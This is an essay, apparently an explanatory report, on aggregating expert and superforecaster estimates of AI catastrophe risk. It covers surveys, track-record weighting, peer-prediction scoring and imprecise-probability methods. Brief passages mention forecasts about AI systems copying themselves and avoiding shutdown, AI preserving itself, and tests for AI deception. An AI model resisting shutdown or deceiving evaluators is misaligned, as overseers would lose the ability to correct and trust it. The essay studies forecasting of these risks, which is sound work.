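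However, a variance split is a poor guide to disagreement about rare events. On a yes-or-no question, a forecast of p has a variance of p × (1 − p). For the concerned and skeptical groups' median forecasts, this variance averages 0.081, and the variance between the two forecasts is 0.010. Disagreement would make up only 11% of the total variance, even though the groups' odds differ by a factor of 208. A similar figure from a survey about extinction would not mean that the experts nearly agreed.

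### Do the skeptics know less?

AI researchers who doubt the danger may never have studied the arguments for it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for evidence of this by surveying 111 AI experts, most of them academics. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The more familiar people were with it, the less they tended to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. Only 15% of those who knew about scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, thought people could always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

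Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with this research rather than from disagreement with it, but the evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Familiarity may not cause even that much, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. About 9% of the sample were safety researchers, most of them from a single AI safety fellowship. They knew the terms and were far more worried than everyone else, which would produce some correlation even if reading had never changed anyone's mind.

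The survey also included an experiment in which Field randomly assigned people to read one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article about AI, and asked for their opinions before and after. No text had a statistically significant effect. The reading took only a few minutes, and only 87 people got past this part of the survey. But the 2023 debate was a far more thorough test of the same idea, and the skeptics' median forecast barely moved. The skeptics had a good chance to learn whatever the concerned group knew and could put into words.

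Field also found that opinions clustered. People who expected AI to remain a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that humans could switch it off and that the risks were exaggerated. Others saw future AI as more like a new species and expected it to try to preserve itself. These two views resemble the reference classes that the two groups used in 2023. Which view a person holds could affect many of their answers at once, much as a prior would.

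### Do they mean the same thing by catastrophe?

Differences in wording can produce gaps as large as the one between the two groups. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. On average, the experts gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would lead to a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took further precautions. The median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% under slow progress and 1% under rapid progress. The odds implied by 21.5% are about 340 times those implied by 0.08%, and about 27 times those implied by 1%.

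Much of this difference must come from the definitions, and the same person could give both answers without contradiction. The panel's definition of catastrophe requires about 800 million deaths, while the one used by Saeri and colleagues requires a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or certain severe harms to democracy or privacy.

Even when a question specifies a number of deaths, people must still decide whether AI caused them. Under rapid progress, the panel's median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, those who gave higher shares argued that AI is becoming involved in every route to catastrophe, so a catastrophe without AI is hard to imagine. Others counted the remaining dangers separately. The two groups could expect the same wars and epidemics and still report different risks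 from AI.

Vague statements cause more trouble. In Field's survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated, while 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both. The two answers are consistent, since someone who puts the risk at 5% may think it serious and also think that people who say 50% are exaggerating. Counting all of the 43% as skeptics would therefore misclassify some of them.

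The concerned and skeptical groups had a written definition and eight weeks to discuss it, so misreadings should explain little of their disagreement. The choice of definition did affect the size of the disagreement, though. The groups' odds differed by a factor of 208 under the original definition, but by a factor of 47 when the question was about AI killing more than 60% of humanity. On a log scale, the second gap is a little over a quarter smaller.

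### Who answers, and where they disagree most

Many surveys of AI risk attract people who already worry about it. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts who volunteer may be more concerned than those who don't, and their participants rated only the risks they considered themselves expert in. Field emailed 1,090 people and got answers from about a tenth of them. The organisers of the 2023 debate selected participants for their opinions. The concerned and skeptical groups in that debate gave estimates that differed by a factor of 208, compared with a factor of 8 between AI experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. This suggests that selection accounts for more than half of the gap between the concerned and skeptical groups on a log scale, although the two studies did not ask exactly the same question.

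Selection explains why the two medians are so far apart, but not why any participant holds their opinion. Profession doesn't explain much either. Murphy and colleagues found wide disagreement among experts as a whole, but only small differences between computer scientists, economists, and people working in industry and policy. This is evidence against the earlier idea that people with the same training end up with the same prior, at least about AI.

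The study by Saeri and colleagues also shows which questions divide experts most. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

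The experts' typical estimates of harm were similar, but they disagreed sharply about how many points to give to catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues write that the Delphi method "exposes rather than resolves" such disagreements. The experts agreed more easily on risks with a record of past cases, such as cybercrime, than on those without one, such as AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend. Differing priors would produce this pattern, because shared data reduce their influence, but so would differing theories about how AI behaves. Some of the disagreement may also have persisted because the later rounds started from each person's previous answers.

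The headline results are averages, so they don't show this disagreement. Saeri and colleagues report that experts, on average, gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. But if nine experts say 2% and a tenth says 90%, the mean is 10.8%. The published 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities, from 16.9% to 26.4%, describes uncertainty about the mean rather than the range of opinion. Taking the mean is again a linear pool with equal weights, so a few high forecasts can determine the result.

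### Different ideas about cause and effect

The remaining explanation is that people have the same facts but disagree about what leads to what. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast had said about AI. They paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones, producing about 7,500 pairs with incompatible conclusions. For each pair they looked for root disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the speakers settled all the others.

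| Type of claim | Share of root disagreements | Share of all claims in the arguments |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| What will happen | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| What is true now | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| What is good or bad | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Most of the few remaining disagreements were about definitions. The speakers talked a lot about present facts but disagreed about them relatively little. This is further evidence that unequal knowledge was not the main reason they disagreed, and it suggests that few of them disagreed because of their values.

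One of the pairs is Yann LeCun, who puts the risk below 0.01%, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts it at 99%. Their odds differ by a factor of about a million. Yet Koçak and colleagues found that both treat extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks good AI systems will protect people from bad ones. Yampolskiy thinks a single failure could be final.

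They also disagree about whether history is a guide. LeCun points out that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies, while Yampolskiy's argument implies that this record is irrelevant to a disaster nobody survives. This is a disagreement about which reference class to use, a choice that many priors come from, although Koçak and colleagues classify it as a disagreement about facts. Their categories don't include priors, so they would have to classify a difference in priors as something else, most often a disagreement about causes or the future.

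The method has other limits. The language models had to supply unstated premises for about three-quarters of the conclusions, and podcast guests may give reasons other than the ones that persuaded them. Still, Koçak and colleagues used a very different method from the 2023 debate and reached much the same conclusion.

Disagreement about causes could account for the whole gap between 20% and 0.12%, even if everyone had the same prior. Suppose two people both start with a 1.7% probability of catastrophe and consider five independent arguments. If one thinks each argument favours catastrophe by 1.7 to 1 and the other thinks each favours safety by 1.7 to 1, they end up at 20% and 0.12%. Neither gives any single argument extreme weight, but someone who heard only their final forecasts would probably assume they had started far apart.

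To tell these cases apart, researchers can ask forecasters how they would respond to particular evidence. The 2023 study did this for future events. Its best question was whether evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid shutdown. The median answers imply that a yes would have a likelihood ratio of about 10 for the skeptics and 1 for the concerned group. The groups' different readings of this evidence would therefore bring them closer together, so that difference can't have caused their disagreement.

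That is some support for different priors, but it concerns one event that has not happened. The concerned group relied more on theoretical arguments, and nobody asked either group how much more probable those arguments would be in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that is not. The disagreement that remains after shared definitions and long discussion could therefore come from different priors, different readings of the arguments, or both. Anyone combining the judgments has reason to separate the two, because people can be shown a flaw in an argument they believe, but a prior may not rest on an argument.

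## Can past accuracy decide whose prior gets more weight?

An aggregator who can't separate a forecaster's prior from their reading of the arguments could instead give more weight to forecasters who have often been right, however they arrived at their numbers.

### Turning a record into weights

The mathematician Roger Cooke set out the best-known method of this kind, the classical model, in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Before answering the main question, experts estimate other quantities from the same field whose true values the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, they give three figures that they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of falling below.

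Over 20 such questions, a perfectly calibrated expert would expect one true value below the lowest figure, nine in each of the two middle ranges and one above the highest. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that such an expert would do at least as badly by chance as the expert being scored. An expert whose counts are 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores 0.62, while one whose counts are 5, 5, 5 and 5 scores 0.00014. Half of the second expert's true values fell outside the range between the lowest and highest figures, which should have held 90% of them.

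Experts could get a good calibration score by giving uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke multiplies that score by a measure of how narrow the ranges are. The product sets each expert's weight in a linear pool, and experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. In 2008 Robert Clemen questioned whether these performance-based weights still beat equal weights on questions not used to set them. Abigail Colson and Cooke tested this in 2017 and found that the performance-based weights usually did.

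Another way to set the weights is Raiffa's formula, which uses Bayes' rule to multiply each forecaster's weight by the probability they gave to what happened. Over several independent questions, these probabilities multiply. If ten events all happen, a forecaster who gave each of them 60% gains weight about sixfold relative to one who gave each 50%. After fifty such events the factor is about 9,000, and the first forecaster has nearly all the weight, even if neither forecast well.

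### The tournament's results

In the 2022 tournament, AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 3% and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate on them. Only 0.18 standard deviations separated the most and least accurate groups of participants, and the differences were not statistically significant. On that evidence, an aggregator who started with equal weights should keep them.

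The results look different for the AI questions alone. Four of them concerned test scores or competitions in which AI did better than most participants expected. The MATH test contains competition problems, MMLU contains exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY contains questions about long texts.

| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
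| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did worse on climate technology. Their median forecast for the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but in 2024 it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

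In all these cases, the experts expected faster change in their own field than the superforecasters did. This made the AI experts more accurate than the superforecasters, because AI advanced quickly, and the climate experts less accurate, because climate technology did not. The AI experts' greater accuracy may therefore reflect a general expectation of progress more than special knowledge of AI.

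Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The no-change rule is close to a pure prior, since it uses no evidence beyond the latest figure. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the rule's success partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Such questions favour people who expect little to change, much as the AI questions favour people who expect rapid progress, so the choice of questions can determine whose prior looks accurate.

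Combining people's forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing between the groups would have. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than the trend.

The Institute also checked whether more accurate participants held different views about long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This is only weak evidence that accuracy and views about risk are unrelated, because few of the 38 questions used to measure accuracy were about AI. With so few questions, the measure of each person's skill is also imprecise, which makes any real correlation look smaller.

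### What the olympiad does to the weights

The olympiad result surprised the forecasters most. Superforecasters had given it 2.3% and experts 8.6%, so with equal starting weights the new weights are

superforecasters: 2.3 ÷ (2.3 + 8.6) = 21%
experts: 8.6 ÷ (2.3 + 8.6) = 79%.

A linear pool of the two groups' median forecasts of extinction from AI rises from 1.7% to 2.4%.

If AI had missed the gold-medal standard, the superforecasters would have gained almost no weight. They had given that outcome a probability of 97.7% and the experts had given it 91.4%, so equal starting weights would have become 52% for the superforecasters and 48% for the experts. Forecasters who give low probabilities to dramatic events gain a little weight each time no such event happens and lose a lot when one does, so a short record can make them look much better or much worse than they are.

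Using all four AI questions would multiply the experts' relative weight by about 65 and leave the superforecasters with 1.5% of the total weight. But that calculation assumes the results were independent, when rapid progress in language models drove all of them. Anyone who underestimated that progress was likely to do badly on all four questions.

The same olympiad weights would raise the linear pool of 20% and 0.12% from 10.1% to 15.8%. Using them here would be a mistake, because the olympiad forecasts are medians for the tournament's experts and superforecasters, not for the two groups in the 2023 debate.

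### Does skill on AI progress carry over to extinction?

The 2.4% figure assumes that whichever group was right about the olympiad is also right about extinction. If an aggregator gives that assumption only a 20% chance of being true and otherwise treats the two questions as unrelated, the experts' weight rises from 50% to 56%, and the pooled estimate rises only from 1.7% to 1.8%.

There is good reason to doubt that past accuracy is closely connected to accuracy about unprecedented AI outcomes. The concerned and skeptical groups disagreed mainly about what would happen after powerful AI arrived, which depends on how governments and companies respond as well as on the technology.

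Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that skill at predicting AI capabilities does not extend to politics, the economy or culture. One example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. It correctly predicted that chatbots would develop into agents, but also a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines, neither of which happened as described. Superforecasters earned their reputation largely on geopolitical questions, so they might deserve more weight on how governments will react, even if experts deserve more on what AI will be able to do.

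Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) described forecasting tournaments in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* as badly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and it is hard to find short-run questions that stand in for long-run outcomes.

The olympiad may matter more as evidence about AI than about forecasters. Raiffa's formula requires updating each group's forecast as well as its weight, but the 2.4% figure uses the groups' medians from 2022. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's median forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2100 were 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If someone accepts those figures, considers only those two scenarios and raises their probability of rapid progress from 20% to 50%, their forecast should rise from 3.6% to 6%. Reweighting the 2022 medians could not have this effect, because a linear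 pool of 3% and 0.38% cannot exceed 3%.

Whether skill carries over is also a question for AI forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) presents a dashboard of risk forecasts by leading AI models, and supports using them partly because one model matched superforecasters on a forecasting benchmark in July 2026. Four models' forecasts of the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Their median was 6%, compared with 2% from the panel's experts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that nobody yet knows how well the models' success on ordinary questions carries over to unusual ones, and that the best human and AI forecasters keep failing to predict AI progress.

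### The expert panel's record

The panel shows how large those failures have been. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 its median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and a 20% chance by 2030. These are seven famous problems in mathematics, each with a $1 million prize, and mathematicians had solved only one of them.

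On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof by an internal AI system that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time (*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion. It also reports that two organisations that work on the proof-checking software Lean endorsed the proof the next day.

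The 60% forecast is less impressive than it looks, because it allowed 15 years for something that happened in little more than one. The forecasts for 2030 are a better test. A quarter of the experts gave a probability of 50% or more, and another quarter gave 10% or less, so Bayes' rule would multiply the weight of the more optimistic quarter relative to the other by at least 5. For 2040, the corresponding figures were 81% and 30%, which would multiply it by only about 2.7.

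Hardly anyone else did better. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of these problems that year. OpenAI set its system to work on all six open problems without expecting it to solve any, according to one of its researchers in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, admits to giving only a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027, despite being more optimistic about mathematics than most of the panel. The panel's median expert expected AI to score 75% by the end of 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might take a doctoral student several days. Todd reports that AI had reached 94% by September 2026.

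The panel has also forecast METR's time horizon, which is the length of the longest software tasks that AI systems can complete reliably enough, measured by how many hours they take a human expert. In spring 2026 the longest horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median year-end forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

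These forecasts were probably too low, but they give no reason to prefer experts to superforecasters, because the two groups' forecasts differed by six minutes. The measurements are also too imprecise to distinguish such close forecasts. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) discusses an earlier model that METR estimated could complete 12-hour tasks about half the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March considered that guess much too conservative.

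Some forecasts were too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years, made many measurable predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they later raised this to about 75%. Todd also notes that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on economic output and employment so far. The skeptics' assumption that the world changes slowly has therefore been wrong about AI's abilities but right so far about the economy. Extinction by 2100 depends on both, so this record doesn't clearly favour either group's prior.

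### How the panel revised its forecasts

In spring 2026, the panel repeated a question for the first time. Nine months earlier, it had asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture level 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which reduced the gap between the two groups by about half.

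Most individuals stayed within one level of their first answer, but 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. Different priors alone can't explain why people moved in opposite directions, so some must have read the news differently, followed different news or answered carelessly on one occasion.

Past accuracy also becomes a less useful guide as the groups' views converge. In 2022 the superforecasters expected slower AI progress than the experts, but by 2026 the panel's superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the panel's experts expected. An aggregator who gave superforecasters less weight because of their olympiad forecasts would penalise them for a view that many may no longer hold.

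### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check

For questions like extinction, researchers have developed several methods that score people's answers against one another's instead of against the outcome.

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for how closely they predict the median forecast of another group, which they can't see. If they expect that group to be careful and well informed, their best guess at its median may be their own best estimate of the truth. Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock proposed the method in 2021 and found that, on questions that resolved, it worked about as well as rewarding accuracy.

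Even with a shared prior, a person's best guess about other people's forecasts can differ from their own forecast. Suppose everyone starts at 50% for some claim, then privately sees a clue that points the right way 70% of the time. Someone whose clue supports the claim moves to 70%. They expect 58% of other people to have seen a supporting clue, so they expect another person's forecast to average 0.58 × 70% + 0.42 × 30%, or about 53%. If they are rewarded according to the squared error of their prediction of that forecast, 53% is their best answer. If the other person is also trying to predict somebody else's answer, the best answer is even closer to 50%. Repeating this step gives the sequence of expectations about expectations that Samet used to test for a common prior, and here the sequence approaches the 50% prior. Discussion beforehand reduces the problem by making private clues public.

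When forecasters have different priors, reciprocal scoring can reward them for stating their opponents' view, so whoever chooses the group they have to predict is choosing whose prior counts. After eight weeks of debate, a skeptic trying to predict the concerned group's median should have said about 20%, and a concerned participant trying to predict the skeptics' median about 0.12%.

In Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec introduced in 2004, people give their own answer and predict the percentage of others who will give each answer. They earn points for accurate predictions and for giving an answer that turns out to be more common than the group predicted. In the example with clues, people who saw a supporting clue predict that 58% will say yes, and everyone else predicts 42%. If the claim is true, about 70% of a large group will say yes, which is more than anyone predicted, so answering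 yes earns points and answering no loses them. Someone with a supporting clue thinks the claim is probably true, so they do best by honestly answering yes.

Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy used the same idea in 2017 to choose between answers. They recommend the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted. Suppose a group is asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 65% say yes, but the group's average prediction was that 75% would. "No" is then surprisingly popular, with 35% instead of the expected 25%, and it is correct, since the capital is Harrisburg. The method works because people who know the right answer also know that others tend to get it wrong.

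Both methods assume that people share a prior about the world and about how opinions arise from it, so they treat an answer that is more common than predicted as a sign that people have evidence for it. Suppose AI experts predict, on average, that 30% of them will say the risk of extinction is above 5%, and 40% do. Many of them may have seen alarming evidence, or more of them than expected may have a pessimistic temperament, which isn't evidence about the danger. In the 2022 tournament, the people who were most worried about AI overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts. That kind of mistake raises the predicted number of worried answers, which makes those answers less likely to be surprisingly popular, however dangerous AI really is.

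Other researchers have tried to do without a common prior. In 2012 Jens Witkowski and David Parkes proposed asking people to predict a colleague's report before and after making their own observation. Suppose two evaluators are about to test an AI system for signs of deception. One thinks there is a 30% chance that a colleague will report such signs, and raises that to 45% after running the test. The other goes from 60% to 75%. Both probably found signs of deception, because both raised their estimates, and their different starting points don't matter. They only have to agree that finding such signs makes it more likely that others will find them too.

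Recording forecasters' expectations before they see the evidence could work for new test results, but nobody did this for most of what AI forecasters already know. Another approach, which Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed in 2013, rewards people when their answers match more often on the same question than across different questions. The aggregator doesn't need to know anyone's prior but does need many similar questions, and there is only one about human extinction by 2100.

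These methods reward people for reporting honestly, but two honest people can still have different priors. If a method worked perfectly on the concerned and skeptical groups, the aggregator would still have to choose how to weight their honest forecasts of 20% and 0.12%.

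## Should the forecasts be combined into one number at all?

An official who can't defend any particular weights doesn't have to combine the forecasts. The official could keep both numbers, ask forecasters for something other than a probability, or make policy without such probabilities.

### Keeping both numbers

Imprecise probability represents an opinion as a set of probabilities instead of a single one. For the concerned and skeptical groups, the set could contain only 20% and 0.12%, or it could also contain every value between them. Trying every possible weight in a linear pool gives that full range.

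Stewart and Ojea Quintana, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*, defend the full interval with an idea from the philosopher Isaac Levi. People who disagree about facts can begin a joint investigation from the beliefs they share and suspend judgment about the rest. If they disagree about probabilities, they can likewise start by ruling out only the probabilities they all reject. An average such as 10.1% stays in the interval as one possible outcome of further investigation, but it is not common ground, because neither group believes it and no new evidence supports it.

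The interval also satisfies unanimity preservation, eventwise independence and external Bayesianity. A single-number rule can satisfy all three only if it always adopts the same person's opinion. If both groups learn the news in the earlier example, which had a likelihood ratio of 10, the range becomes 1.2% to 71.4%, whether they form it before or after updating. Stewart and Ojea Quintana, in *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning*, extend this result to several other ways of revising beliefs.

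If only the skeptical group learns the news, the range becomes 1.2% to 20%, so most of the news's effect is lost. Stewart and Ojea Quintana accept this because evidence only one side has is not common ground. That makes sense at the start of an investigation, but it is a drawback for an official who wants to use everything the forecasters know.

Elkin and Wheeler, in *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*, give another reason not to average. One meteorologist thinks there is a 40% chance of rain tomorrow and a 20% chance that a biased coin will land heads today. Another puts the chances at 55% for rain and 60% for heads. Both think the coin has nothing to do with the weather. But if they average their probabilities for each combination of coin and weather, the chance of rain becomes 51% if the coin lands heads and 45% if it lands tails. Someone who adopted the average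 should therefore be willing to pay to see the coin before forecasting the weather.

Keeping only the two original opinions avoids this absurdity. The full interval also includes their averages, which bring it back, so Elkin and Wheeler allow the full interval but don't require it. This choice matters mainly for panels that forecast several risks at once.

Elkin and Wheeler interpret the ends of the range as buying and selling prices. For a ticket that pays $100 if AI causes an existential catastrophe, the two groups together would pay at most 12 cents and sell for no less than $20. Elkin and Wheeler think each forecaster should personally adopt both prices, since disagreement from someone with the same evidence, expertise and powers of reasoning suggests that the forecaster's own price may be wrong. The two groups did not trust each other's reasoning as much as their own, so their members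 could reasonably refuse to adopt both prices. An official could still use the range to describe the groups' opinions.

Even then, if the groups held independent evidence, the right answer could lie outside the range, as some results of the multiplicative pool did. This is less of a worry after an eight-week debate.

### What can go wrong with a range

The most extreme members of a panel set its range. Elkin and Pettigrew point out that an expert who knows this could submit a forecast near 0 or 1 and leave the group with a range such as 1% to 99%. The range from 0.12% to 20% is fairly narrow only because it uses medians. The participants' final forecasts ran from 0.0001% to 55%. Even evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10,000 would raise the lowest forecast only to about 1%. If a member said exactly 0%, the bottom of the range would stay at 0% whatever the evidence.

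Adding people to the panel can only widen the range or leave it unchanged. The decision theorist Robert Nau raised this objection to a similar method. Stewart and Ojea Quintana reply that a larger group has less common ground, and that evidence, rather than pooling, should narrow the range. They also say that people often don't seek common ground with someone they consider poorly informed. But then somebody has to decide who is informed enough to include. Elkin and Pettigrew note that there is no settled way to give a member of the set less weight, so choosing the members has to replace the weighting used in an average.

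Evidence can also widen a range. Some of this widening comes only from the probability scale, because shared evidence leaves the ratio between the groups' odds unchanged. A stranger kind, called dilation, can happen whichever way the evidence turns out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* explains it with a puzzle by Roger White that also works for AI forecasts. Suppose someone who knows the future writes the true answer, "catastrophe" or "no catastrophe", on the heads side of a fair coin and the false answer on the tails side. Neither group can see which side is heads, and before the toss both give heads a 50% chance.

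The coin lands with "catastrophe" facing up. This side is heads only if a catastrophe is coming, so the skeptical group now gives heads 0.12% and the concerned group gives it 20%. If the other side had landed up, they would have said 99.88% and 80%. The groups know in advance that either result will turn their agreement into disagreement. In White's version, you know nothing about the claim on the coin, and your range for heads widens from exactly 50% to the full 0% to 100%.

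Neither group has made a mistake. What each group can infer about heads from the toss depends on how likely it thinks a catastrophe is, and the groups never agreed about that. Real news about AI could have a similar effect, since forecasters in the 2023 study disagreed about whether explosive economic growth would make catastrophe more or less likely. An official therefore shouldn't treat the width of a range as a measure of how little anyone knows.

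A range may also not be enough to make a decision. A government that would intervene at 5% can't decide whether to act from a range of 0.12% to 20% alone, so it needs another rule for what to do when the range includes values above and below its threshold.

### Separating evidence from ignorance

Neither a range nor a single probability shows how much evidence each forecaster thinks they have. Lohn (2026), in the CSET brief *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests also asking experts how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen, and how strong it is that one won't. The answers give three numbers that add up to one, written [C, N, I], where C is certainty that there will be a catastrophe, N is certainty that there won't, and I is ignorance.

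The technical term Belief means C, and Plausibility means C + I, or everything that the evidence does not count against. The die described earlier has one star, two blank faces and three unseen faces, so its triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief in a star is 1/6 and Plausibility is 4/6. To get a probability, Lohn leaves out the ignorance and divides C by C + N, which gives 1/3.

The triplets [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both correspond to a probability of 0.25, so a policymaker who heard only "25%" could not tell apart the experts who gave them. The first expert claims to have all the relevant information and finds catastrophe fairly implausible, with a Plausibility of 25%. The second has almost no evidence either way, which leaves catastrophe with a Plausibility of 99.7%.

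People with very different probabilities can also have the same Belief. Lohn shows this for the two groups' initial medians, and it is also true of their final medians, since the triplet [0.0006, 0.0024, 0.997] gives 20% and [0.0006, 0.4994, 0.5] gives 0.12%. If these triplets were the groups' real opinions, the groups would agree about the evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it. But nobody asked them for triplets, and Lohn thinks the reasons they gave suggest that their Beliefs differed.

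Turning a triplet into a probability still requires something like a prior. Lohn's formula in effect assumes that the unseen faces of the die resemble the seen ones. If each unseen face instead has an even chance of being a star, the probability is 5/12. Splitting the ignorance evenly in [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] raises the probability from 25% to 49.9%, because when ignorance is this large, the assumption about what you don't know determines nearly the whole answer.

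### Combining experts who admit ignorance

In an example from Lohn's appendix, two experts put the risk of catastrophe at 15% and 20%. An analyst considers each only 30% reliable, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities for and against catastrophe by 0.3 and counts the other 70% as ignorance. This gives [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. If the experts' evidence is independent, the analyst can multiply every part of one triplet by every part of the other:

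| | Second expert: catastrophe, 0.06 | Second expert: no catastrophe, 0.24 | Second expert: ignorance, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert: catastrophe, 0.045 | 0.0027, catastrophe | 0.0108, conflict | 0.0315, catastrophe |
| First expert: no catastrophe, 0.255 | 0.0153, conflict | 0.0612, no catastrophe | 0.1785, no catastrophe |
| First expert: ignorance, 0.7 | 0.042, catastrophe | 0.168, no catastrophe | 0.49, ignorance |

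The entries for catastrophe add up to 0.076 and those for conflict add up to 0.026. Yager's rule counts the conflict as more ignorance, which gives a Belief of 7.6% and a Plausibility of 59%. Dempster's rule drops the conflict and rescales the rest, which gives 7.8% and 58%. The combined Belief is higher than either expert's because each has evidence where the other is ignorant.

The two rules nearly agree here, but the results for the concerned and skeptical groups depend heavily on how the analyst interprets their forecasts:

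| How the analyst reads 20% and 0.12% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rest of each forecast is ignorance | Either | 20.1% | 100% |
| The rest is evidence against catastrophe | Dempster | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| The rest is evidence against catastrophe | Yager | 0.02% | 20.1% |
| Evidence against, with each group 30% reliable | Dempster | 4.3% | 54% |
| Evidence against, with each group 30% reliable | Yager | 4.2% | 55% |

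When neither expert admits any ignorance, Dempster's rule is the same as the simple multiplicative pool, so it gives 0.03% again. For experts who have studied the same evidence, Lohn recommends pooling the triplets geometrically. At 30% reliability, that gives the two groups a Belief of 0.5% and a Plausibility of 72%. An analyst who guesses the triplets can therefore get almost any result, so the method is useful only if the experts supply them.

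Strong conflict between judgments causes further trouble, and Lohn acknowledges that some combinations have paradoxical results. The best-known example comes from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. One doctor gives a patient a 99% chance of meningitis and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Another gives concussion 99% and a tumour 1%. The tumour is the only diagnosis that neither doctor rules out, so Dempster's rule gives it a Belief of 100%, although both doctors thought it very unlikely. Yager's rule gives the tumour a Belief of 0.01% and assigns the other 99.99% to ignorance, which is safer but gives the patient almost no information.

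For forecasts of 99% and 0.01%, close to those of Yampolskiy and LeCun, the conflict is 0.99. Dempster's rule discards this conflict and gives a probability of about 1%, while Yager's rule gives a Belief of 0.01% and a Plausibility of 99%. The concerned and skeptical groups' forecasts conflict much less, by about 0.2 if neither group admits ignorance.

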